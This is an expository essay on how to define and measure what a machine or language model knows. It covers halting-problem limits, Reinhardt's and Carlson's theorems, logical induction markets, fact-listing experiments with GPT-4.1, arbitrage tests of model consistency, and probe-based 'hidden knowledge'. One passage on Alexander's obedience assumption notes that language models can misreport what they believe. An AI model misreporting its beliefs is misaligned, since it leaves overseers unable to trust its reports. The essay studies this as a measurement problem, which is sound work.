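No program can decide which statements are theorems, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist.

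The two problems are connected because any program that halts has a finite run, and we can turn a record of that run into a proof from the Peano axioms that it halts. If a program runs forever, there is no such proof, since the axioms are true. "This program halts" is therefore a theorem exactly when the program halts.

### Why a yes-or-no question is not enough

A simpler definition would count φ as known if the machine answers "yes" to the question "Do you know φ? (Yes or no)". Alexander proves that this definition gives poor results even for an ideal machine that always answers and never says "yes" to a falsehood.

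1. If it said "yes" to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, we could ask it about any program, "Do you know that this program halts?" For a program that halts, the statement is a theorem, so the machine would say "yes". For one that does not halt, the statement is false, so it would say "no". The machine would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.
2. There must therefore be theorems to which it says "no". Of these, take one with the shortest possible proof and call it φ.
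3. If φ is an axiom, the machine fails to affirm an axiom of arithmetic.
4. If φ is not an axiom, the last step of its proof derives it from two earlier lines, ψ and "ψ implies φ". (Every proof in Peano arithmetic can take a form in which this is the only rule.) Both lines have shorter proofs than φ, so the machine says "yes" to both. It affirms ψ and "ψ implies φ" but not φ.

Alexander concludes that the yes-or-no definition is unsuitable, because an AGI should certainly know the axioms and be able to draw a one-step inference.

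The proof needs the machine to answer every question in a finite time, however long. Alexander infers this from the assumption that the machine is deterministic, but a deterministic machine can also run forever. If allowed to, it could search through all possible proofs, answer "yes" when it found one of φ, and otherwise never reply. It would then answer "yes" to every theorem, and the objection would fail. The same proof applies to any knowledge algorithm that is sound for arithmetic.

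### Axioms about knowledge as claims about the list

Logicians usually describe an ideal knower with axioms. Under Alexander's definition, each axiom becomes a claim about how the machine responds to the command.

| Axiom | What it claims about the list |
|---|---|
| K(φ), if φ is logically valid | The list includes every logically valid sentence. |
| If K(φ → ψ) and K(φ), then K(ψ) | If the list includes "φ implies ψ" and φ, it also includes ψ. |
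| If K(φ), then φ | Every sentence on the list is true. |
| If K(φ), then K(K(φ)) | If the list includes φ, it also includes "I know φ". |

*A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) uses these axioms to classify machines and doesn't require every machine to satisfy them. One of its very simple examples is a machine that lists nothing, and so lists nothing false. Another lists every sentence, including 0 ≠ 0, and fails the third axiom. A third machine lists exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. It is truthful but does not know that it is, because its list does not include "if I know φ, then φ" for every φ.

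The first axiom alone is very demanding. Koellner (2018) points out in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that most logically valid sentences contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe. The first two axioms together bring back logical omniscience, which derivability accounts were supposed to avoid. A machine that lists everything it can prove from the Peano axioms already knows the digits of the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1, since it would eventually print them. Aaronson wanted an account of knowledge on which people can learn new things just by thinking, but this machine cannot learn any arithmetic that way, because it already counts as knowing whatever it would work out.

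### Knowing which machine one is

Logicians number all possible programs, so a machine's own code corresponds to some number e. "Program e lists φ" is then a statement of arithmetic, which the machine can reason about like any other. There are two things that it might know about itself:

- its truthfulness: for every sentence φ, it knows "if I know φ, then φ";
- its code: for a particular number e and every sentence φ, it knows "I know φ if and only if program e lists φ".

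In the 1980s William Reinhardt showed that a truthful machine that knows arithmetic and reasons logically cannot know both its own code and that it is truthful. Alexander's 2011 paper gives a short proof, which uses a method of Kurt Gödel's to construct an arithmetical sentence G equivalent to "program e never lists G", where e is the program that lists what the machine knows.

1. Suppose that G is false. Then program e lists G. The machine is program e, so it knows G. Whatever it knows is true, so G is true, which contradicts the assumption. G must therefore be true.
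2. This reasoning uses only arithmetic, the machine's code and its truthfulness. The machine knows all three, so it can reason in the same way, and G appears on its list.
3. The machine's list is the list of program e. Program e therefore does list G, which makes G false.

This is a contradiction, so no such machine exists. A machine that lists the Peano axioms, both kinds of statement about itself, and everything that follows from them must also list something false.

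The result depends on the machine knowing that it is truthful, a condition that is lost when people shorten the result to "a machine cannot know its own code". *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a truthful machine that knows its code but does not know that it is truthful. For each number n, the construction uses a program that lists everything that follows from the Peano axioms, the other laws of knowledge and the statement "I know exactly what program n lists". For most values of n, this program and program n produce different lists, so the statement is false. But a theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that for at least one n the lists are the same and the statement is true. The resulting machine cannot carry out step 1 for itself because it lacks the premise that it is truthful. It never lists G, so G is true.

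A machine can also know that it is truthful and that it is some program, as long as it does not know which program. Similarly, a person can know that one of the hundred keys on a ring opens a door without knowing which key. Reinhardt conjectured that such a machine is possible, and Timothy Carlson proved it in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000). Carlson divided knowledge into layers, roughly what the machine knows after each of a series of times, and indexed the times by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. Alexander later found an elementary proof of a weaker version in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013).

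The impossibility result applies to any AGI that meets the assumptions. Alexander notes that Carlson's result does not transfer to AGIs as easily, because the machine Carlson constructed need not be an AGI. Carlson's result is only some evidence that an AGI could know it was a machine.

These results were originally about people. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems show that the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later made a similar argument. Koellner replies that the theorems rule out only an ideal mathematician who knows which program matches their own mathematical output. The theorems still allow the mathematician to know that such a program exists, without knowing which one it is.

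The limit may not be special to machines. If a language has a predicate for knowledge that applies directly to sentences, we can construct a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". Reasoning as in step 1 proves it, and anyone who follows the proof should then know it, which is impossible. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, points out that this argument doesn't depend on the knower being a machine, and he suspects that our concept of mathematical knowledge is itself slightly inconsistent. Epistemic Arithmetic avoids the paradox because its K is not a predicate of this kind. But a machine that knows its own code can express the same thought in plain arithmetic, as "program e never lists this sentence".

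### A derivation that depends on cooperation

Alexander's definition is a derivability account because the machine, given the command, lists each sentence it knows after finitely many steps. The definition also depends on behaviour, since the only evidence is the machine's response to an instruction in English, and nobody examines what it can prove. An inferred-belief account also starts from behaviour, but it can weigh one response against others, while Alexander lets a single response settle what the machine knows.

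Suppose a machine leaves the factors of a large number off its list but uses them to read encrypted messages. By Alexander's definition, it does not know the factors, but an observer who saw it reading the messages would have good reason to say it does. Alexander excludes this case by assuming that the machine is obedient. We would have to test that assumption for a real system, since language models can misreport what they believe.

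Watching the list can confirm that the machine knows a sentence φ but can never show that it doesn't, because even if φ hasn't appeared after a billion sentences, it may still come next. Sometimes we can prove from the machine's code that φ will never appear. For example, a machine that lists only theorems of Peano arithmetic will never list 0 ≠ 0. But there is no general method for finding such proofs, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

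The definition also doesn't capture how confident a machine is in a sentence. A machine that considers an unproved conjecture very likely might list neither the conjecture nor its negation, just as a machine with no opinion would. We can count the false sentences on a list, but we cannot test calibration without stated probabilities.

### Lists from real language models

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, gave language models a similar command, but about facts in general instead of arithmetic. They asked each model to "return all facts that you know" about a subject on a given topic, such as King Hammurabi for ancient Babylon. The model replied with short statements, each linking the subject to something else. Every new name on the topic then became a subject in turn, until no new names were left.

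With OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, all thirty runs in the basic set-up finished, ten on each of three topics. A run on Babylon took about three hours and produced roughly 11,700 statements. But when Giordano and Razniewski translated the prompt into nine other languages, the Italian, German and French runs were still going after 96 hours, mostly adding slight variations on names already listed. Three of the five other models they tried did not finish either. Llama 4 Scout produced about 2.5 million statements on Babylon, most of them made up, and a smaller model called Teuken kept adding syllables to a king's name. So an endless list can come from a repetitive loop as well as from unlimited knowledge.

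The lists also varied between runs, even though Giordano and Razniewski used the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Only about a third of the names that appeared in either of two Babylon runs appeared in both with the same wording. Some of the differences were only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", but one run gave 14 statements about Hammurabi and another gave the same 14 and 26 more. Two of the ten runs gave seven statements about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight gave none. If we test with one run, whether the model knows these seven statements depends on which run we choose.

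The lists also fail Alexander's versions of the axioms. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, examined 100 million statements from GPT-4.1, which had cost over $14,000 to collect. Another model checked a sample against web search results and judged about 75% of it true. The list often lacked simple consequences of its own statements. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true, but only 16% of the spouse statements appeared in both directions. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing ones, it gave the right name 9% of the time, returned nothing 13% of the time and made something up in the rest. So more time for the original listing would probably not have filled many of these gaps.

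In other cases the budget does explain what is missing. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, following the links in each article to new subjects. They warn that a fact's absence from the articles is not evidence that the model lacks it, and that many articles lead to no others only because the run stopped there. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, let users set the budget, with limits on running time, cost and the number of subjects, and they call the resulting list a lower bound on what the model holds. That is reasonable as a bound on what the model would state, but too generous as a bound on what it knows, because many of the statements may be false.

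As with a knowledge algorithm, a usable version of Alexander's definition would have to specify the exact procedure and its budget. A model would know a statement, relative to that procedure and budget, if the statement is true and appears on the list. If it doesn't appear, the result should count as "?", not "No". This definition has the same defect Alexander found in the yes-or-no question. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, so any finite list leaves some out. That is a good reason to reject a definition of ideal knowledge, but every real machine has this limitation.

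Reinhardt's theorem does not apply here, because it assumes that the list includes everything that follows from what is on it. A real machine could list "if I know G, then G", "I know G if and only if program e lists G" and "G is true if and only if program e never lists G", and then stop. All three would be true, and there would be no contradiction because the machine would never list G, which follows from them.

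Repeated runs add some information, because we can count how often a statement appears. The seven statements about the Celestial Bull appeared in two runs out of ten. That frequency estimates the chance that the procedure will produce them, not the model's credence in them. A model could be sure of a fact and rarely list it, or list a guess in every run.

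## Probabilities for statements not yet proved

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. No computer could calculate that digit by the usual methods, so a knowledge algorithm asked whether the digit is a 7 would have to return "?". Most people would still put the chance at about 10%, because there are ten possible digits and they have no reason to favour any of them. The derivability accounts described so far cannot represent this probability.

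Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind. Suppose we know which program a computer runs but not what it will output. If the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and we haven't done the calculation, our uncertainty is logical and we can remove it just by thinking for longer.

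### Why ordinary probability theory does not help

The standard possible-worlds models allow an arithmetical statement only probability 1 or 0, and so do the laws of probability, which require B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950. One fix is to apply the requirement only after someone has proved the implication, but that leaves open what probability to assign before then.

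A common argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, known as a Dutch book. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that avoiding every Dutch book is too strict a requirement, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can set up such bets. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every bookmaker. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that their reasoner avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers with efficient strategies.

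They also give up on obeying the laws of probability exactly on any given day. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) helps to explain why. It examines a 1982 framework that gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. The sentences with probability 1 would then be exactly the true ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick those out. So no such formula can define the probabilities, and no program can compute them. A weaker framework, based on what is provable, makes the probabilities definable but still not computable. A program can at best produce a series of approximations.

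### A market in unproved statements

Logical induction describes such a series as the daily prices in a market. It has three parts:

- The deductive process releases a finite set of proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The market sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The price of φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the reasoner's credence in φ on that day.
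- A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. It is efficiently computable if a program can work out its orders for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

The reasoner has to buy and sell at the listed prices, so its stated probabilities are also the odds at which it bets. A language model's stated probabilities may not match the odds at which it would bet.

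Garrabrant and colleagues value shares in sentences that nobody has proved by considering what they would be worth in every world that is still plausible. A world is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" or "false" to sentences in a way that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything the deductive process has released by then true. Many of these worlds are impossible, like those Halpern and Pucella used. For example, a world in which 1,597 is composite stays plausible until the deductive process has released enough to rule it out.

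A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. A market that kept the price of "1,597 is prime" at 50 cents forever would fail the criterion, because a trader could buy one share a day. Once the deductive process released the sentence, every share would be worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's gains would grow by 50 cents a day without limit. Its losses could never exceed what it spent before the release.

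Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is, and that a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if shares paid out only when someone found a proof, their prices would be credences about what is provable. Valuing them in plausible worlds lets an unprovable sentence keep a positive price and keeps the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to $1.

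### How the algorithm sets prices

The criterion would be of little interest if no program could meet it. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that does, for any deductive process. On day n it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that includes every efficiently computable trader. A program can generate this list by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit.
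2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could take a copy over its budget in some plausible world.
3. It adds all the copies together into one combined trader, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2^(k+b).
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for that day gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world.

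The combined trader can therefore never gain more than $1 in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The combined trader contains a fixed fraction of that copy, and the weights limit the other copies' total losses to $2. So the combined trader would also gain without limit, which step 4 rules out.

Step 4 needs suitable prices to exist, which is not obvious because the orders depend on the prices. Consider a sentence that says "my price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so traders should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so they should sell. If they switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which they did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so that at some price between 40 and 60 cents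 the traders neither buy nor sell. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices at which the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make money. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these by trying one set after another.

### Prices in the long run

The theorems about logical inductors assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly those worlds that contradict them. These assumptions are enough to ensure that, for every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit as n grows. If the price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy a share low, sell it high, and repeat this for ever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and they are $1 for every theorem and $0 for every sentence the axioms refute.

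This alone is easy to achieve. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same theory, points out that a reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and raise it to 1 when it found a proof. In the limit, it would assign 1 to all the theorems and nothing else. But this reasoner is hardly better than a knowledge algorithm that returns "?" until it has a proof.

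The theorem on provable patterns, called provability induction, goes further. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a single program can write down, taking a number of steps for φₙ that is polynomial in n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

For large enough n, the price of the nth theorem, φₙ, is close to $1 by day n. The proofs can be any length, so the deductive process may release φₙ much later than day n. If the axioms refute every sentence in the list, the prices approach 0 instead.

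For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but nobody can prove this in general. We can prove it for any particular input by running the program and waiting. The statement "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, so its price on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the run takes far longer than n days. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1, whether or not traders can tell which is true. But the price of the statement that every input gives 0, 1 or 2 approaches a limit below $1, because only theorems have a limiting price of $1.

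The theorem also applies to small primes. A program can test n by division in a number of steps polynomial in n and write down whichever of "n is prime" and "n is composite" is true. Every sentence it writes is a theorem, so the price on day n of the sentence about n approaches $1 as n grows. This limit doesn't determine the price of "1,597 is prime" on day 1,597, which could be anything.

If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the day-n price of "the nth program halts" also approaches $1 as n grows, however long the programs run. If the listed programs never halt, traders can drive down the price of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps", for any computable function f. This doesn't solve the halting problem, because there is no general way to tell when the prices become reliable.

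### Calibration and unbiasedness

The next theorems compare the prices with the truth. They all concern a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write down efficiently, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. They all use the price of φₙ on day n.

| Theorem | Further condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring calibration | The price lies between a and b infinitely often. | Among the sentences priced between a and b, if the fraction that is true settles down, it settles between a and b. If it never settles, it still keeps returning arbitrarily close to some value between a and b. |
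| Recurring unbiasedness | An efficient rule picks out infinitely many of the sentences. It may use past and present prices, but only in a continuous way. | Among these sentences, the average price minus the fraction that is true keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0. If it settles down, it settles at 0. |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | In addition, the rule spaces the sentences out, so that an efficient program can determine whether each one is true before the next comes up. | The difference settles at 0. |

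(In the exact statements, a rule can also count a sentence in part, with a weight between 0 and 1. The counted weights must add up to infinity. In the calibration theorem, prices just inside a or b count in part.)

The qualification about fractions that never settle is necessary because a poor calibration record can come from related questions rather than bad judgement. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a cluster states that the same far-off digit of pi is even. A reasoner who cannot compute these digits should give every sentence 50%. If the cluster of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and the reasoner looks badly underconfident. If the next cluster, of 10,000, is false, the figure falls to 10% or less and the reasoner looks badly overconfident, although 50% was the right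 probability every time.

Good calibration proves little by itself. The forecaster who gave every number up to 100 a 25% chance of being prime was well calibrated but did not distinguish primes from other numbers. If too few of the statements a reasoner rates at 80% are true, it can improve its calibration by also giving 80% to some statements it is sure of. The unbiasedness theorems are stronger because they apply to every group of sentences that an efficient rule can pick out. If numbers ending in 7 were prime more often than their prices implied, a trader could use such a rule to find those numbers and profit from the bias.

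### Far-off digits of pi

Let φₙ be the statement that the digit of pi in position 10ⁿ is a 7, so that φ₁₀₀ is about the digit in Yuan's question. A program can write φₙ down quickly, because 10ⁿ has only n + 1 digits. Calculating the digit by the usual methods takes at least about 10ⁿ steps, which soon exceeds any fixed power of n. The digits have to be this far out, because if φₙ were about the nth digit, a program could compute it in the time allowed on day n, and by provability induction the price would approach $1 when φₙ was true and $0 when it was false. Garrabrant and colleagues use digits much further out than these.

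We also have to assume that the digits look random to every efficient trader. Precisely, the fraction of the φₙ that are true must approach a tenth, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite selection from it that an efficient rule can make, including rules that use the prices. The theory does not prove this about pi, but if it holds, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 0.1 by a theorem on pseudorandom sequences.

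To see why, suppose the price stayed at 5 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait until the deductive process settled whether that digit was a 7, and then buy a share in the current day's statement. Buying 1,000 shares this way would cost $50, and about 100 of them would pay $1 each, for a profit of about $50. The trader's possible losses are limited, because it never has more than one unsettled share and, by the assumption, its purchases can't keep losing in the long run. If the price stayed at 15 cents, the trader could sell shares instead, collecting $150 on 1,000 sales and paying out about $100. Only a price that approaches 10 cents leaves no such profit.

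The price of each φₙ eventually goes from 10 cents to $1 or $0, because the deductive process settles φₙ. The ten prices for "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9" approach a total of $1 by day n whether or not the digits look random, because this follows from arithmetic alone.

The trader in this example is extremely slow. Suppose the deductive process needs about 10ⁿ days to settle φₙ. If the trader buys its first share on day 1, it buys the second on about day 10, the third on about day 10^10, or ten billion, and the fourth on a day whose number has about ten billion digits. A different trading strategy might profit sooner, but the proof needs only a trader that profits eventually.

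### What the criterion leaves open

No general deadline exists for the prices to become accurate. Suppose that we could compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. We could then find out whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

1. One search looks for a proof of φ. If φ is a theorem, this search succeeds.
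2. The other looks for a day, after the deadline for some margin, on which the price of φ is still further than that margin from $1. If φ is not a theorem, its price has a limit below $1, so this search succeeds.

One of the two would always succeed, so we would have a general method for deciding what is provable. There is no such method, so nobody can compute the deadlines.

The criterion also allows any finite number of days with bad prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we set all its prices to 0 on day 23. By the same theorem, we could replace its prices on the first million days with any others. So no finite record of a system's credences can show whether the system meets the criterion, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to check what a real system knows. A trained language model gives a finite number of answers, from weights that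 don't change in ordinary use, so the criterion does not describe it.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm takes too long to run because each day it has to simulate more traders and search for prices by brute force. It also cannot devote its computation to a question that somebody needs answered. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computation can do.

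Critics have objected that all the results hold only in the long run. One reader of the online post *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* replied that the same is true of half of theoretical computer science, and that the algorithm is meant as an existence proof, to show that a program can have all these properties together. I think this is a good defence of the theory, because before 2016 it was not clear that a program could have credences in every arithmetical statement and keep them calibrated in any general sense. But an existence proof doesn't show whether another system has good credences, or how to find out.

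### Later work

Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach from credences to decisions, including bets on digits of pi and games against other agents. In their theory, hypotheses predict rewards for certain choices. A rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predicted rewards materialise. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. FairBot, one such program, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so an unfinished proof is no use to it. A logical inductor could assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" while the search for a proof continues.

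Another line of work tries to estimate quantities from arguments instead of from a record of past success. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from mathematicians' informal rule of treating two things as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For two far-off digits of pi, the rule gives a chance of 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%, that both are 7s. The open problem is to find an estimator that accepts all the sound arguments of this kind and rejects the spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues this work, in the hope that every mathematical expression has an argument that explains it in a form such an estimator can use, so that no outrageous coincidence goes unexplained.

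*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) applies limited traders to actual language models and names logical induction as a forerunner. These traders can bet on only a few logically related statements at a time, and they count only profits that are certain whatever the facts. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "1,597 is prime" and 0.6 to "1,597 is not prime". A trader can sell one share in each for a total of $1.20 and must pay out exactly $1, because exactly one of the statements is true. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test works on a finite set of answers.

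Dragonevskiy found that the probabilities given by models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights were already close to consistent when the question's format stayed the same. Changing the format or negating the statement let a bettor make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked against odds set by those probabilities. The largest profit came from a 7-billion-weight model, on facts it was unsure of.

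Dragonevskiy argues that training a model to predict text can itself cause such inconsistencies. Suppose that half of the training text comes from an author who asserts φ and half from an author who denies it. Each author writes in their own style 70% of the time and in the other's style 30% of the time. A perfect predictor of this text gives φ a probability of 0.7 after a prompt in the first author's style and 0.3 after one in the second's. A trader can buy a bet on φ at 30 cents, sell it at 70 and keep 40 cents whether φ is true or not. A larger model or more text of the same kind would not remove this inconsistency. Both probabilities are correct predictions of what the text will say, so we shouldn't read them as credences in φ.

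Training against such a trader cut its profits from negated statements by a factor of about 100. But in half of the runs, the model's probabilities became uninformative until Dragonevskiy added a training term that rewarded calibration. At 7 billion weights, the most consistent models were also almost completely confident on most questions, which is an easy way to be consistent. For example, a model that gives 0 to "1,597 is prime" and 1 to its negation is consistent but wrong, and no trader of this kind can profit from it. In Garrabrant's market, such prices could not last, because the deductive process eventually releases the proof that 1,597 is prime. Dragonevskiy's test has no such process, so it can detect contradictions between a model's answers but not errors of fact.

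## Scoring answers to measure what a language model knows

Dragonevskiy's test compares a model's answers only with one another. When researchers know the right answer to a question, they can also check whether the model rates it above the wrong ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of knowledge on this check.

A single reply from a model is weak evidence of what it knows, since the reply can change with the wording of the question. Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer, because it chooses the first token before computing probabilities for the later ones. A model that correctly replies "NYC" may also fail to recognise "New York City" as a correct answer.

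### The share of pairs in the right order

The definition needs a scoring function, which is a rule that uses the model to give each candidate answer a number, higher for answers judged more likely correct. For a question q, we pair every correct answer a with every plausible wrong answer b. If S(q, a) is the score of a as an answer to q, then

K(q) = (number of pairs in which S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)

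Suppose that the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" and the scores are as follows:

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Yes | 0.60 |
| Bonn | No | 0.20 |
| The city of Berlin | Yes | 0.10 |
| Hamburg | No | 0.05 |
| Munich | No | 0.01 |

Two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in five of them, but in the sixth "Bonn" scores higher than "The city of Berlin". So K is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5 on average.

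To measure how well a model knows a fact, Gekhman and colleagues average K over different wordings of the question. If the average is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly. This is a derivability account in which knowledge comes in degrees. The result depends on the scoring function, just as what counts as known under a knowledge algorithm depends on the algorithm.

The result also depends on which wrong answers are used. Almost any scoring function would put "Berlin" above "Buenos Aires", so a list of easy wrong answers makes K uninformative. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect wrong answers from the model's own replies, which tend to be harder for it to distinguish from the correct answer.

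### Hidden knowledge

An external scoring function may use only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. An internal one may also use the model's activations. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external functions:

- the probability that the model writes the answer when asked the question;
- the same probability adjusted for the length of the answer;
- the probability that the model replies "correct" when shown the question with the answer and asked to judge it.

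The internal function was a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. They train it by adjusting its weights on examples labelled as correct or wrong, without changing the language model.

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, gave these scores:

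| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

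When answering freely, the model usually gave "BMW" and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The classifier, however, ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scoring function gives a higher average K than every external one, by a margin too large to be due to chance. To look for hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues put about 1,700 questions each to Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, which are open models from 2024 with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions were about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the right one if it was missing, and had another language model mark them all.

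The classifier's K was higher than the best external function's for every model and type of question. On average it was 40% higher in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external function, so these models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the classifier still ranked it above every wrong one. This share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. One interpretation is that the model has stored these facts but fails to recall them.

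Picking the answer with the highest classifier score from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Whatever an algorithm can extract

Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, propose a broader derivability account. They distinguish:

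- explicit knowledge: the questions that a model answers correctly, with high enough probability, by generating text within a fixed computation budget;
- implicit knowledge: the questions that any algorithm can answer within a fixed budget if it has access to the probabilities that the model gives to texts.

Epistemic logic uses both terms differently, and its implicit knowledge has no budget.

One such algorithm tests a statement s by comparing its probability after two different introductions:

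Δ(s) = log P(s after "The following statement is true:") − log P(s after "The following statement is false:")

The algorithm returns "true" if Δ(s) is positive. It works even on a model that has learned only to predict text and does not reliably answer questions. Another algorithm could compare the probabilities a model gives to several proposed solutions to a problem, because a model may give a correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one even when it cannot produce the correct solution itself.

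Generating text is an algorithm that uses the model's probabilities, so a model implicitly knows everything it knows explicitly in this sense. But it can also know things implicitly that it doesn't know explicitly. Suppose a text has ten tokens, each with probability 1/10 given the ones before it. An algorithm with access to these probabilities can quickly multiply them to get the probability of the text. Someone who could only sample from the model would need about ten billion samples to see the text once.

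Hongler and colleagues allow access only to the model's output probabilities, so their definition includes every external scoring function that fits the budget but excludes classifiers that read activations. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal function to beat every possible external function. Gekhman and colleagues tested three, and a better one could narrow or close the gap.

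Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case where most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. They gave language models some premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. It did in half of the 1,200 trials. In the other half, they had made a single change so that it didn't. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "YES" every time, so it was right in half of the trials.

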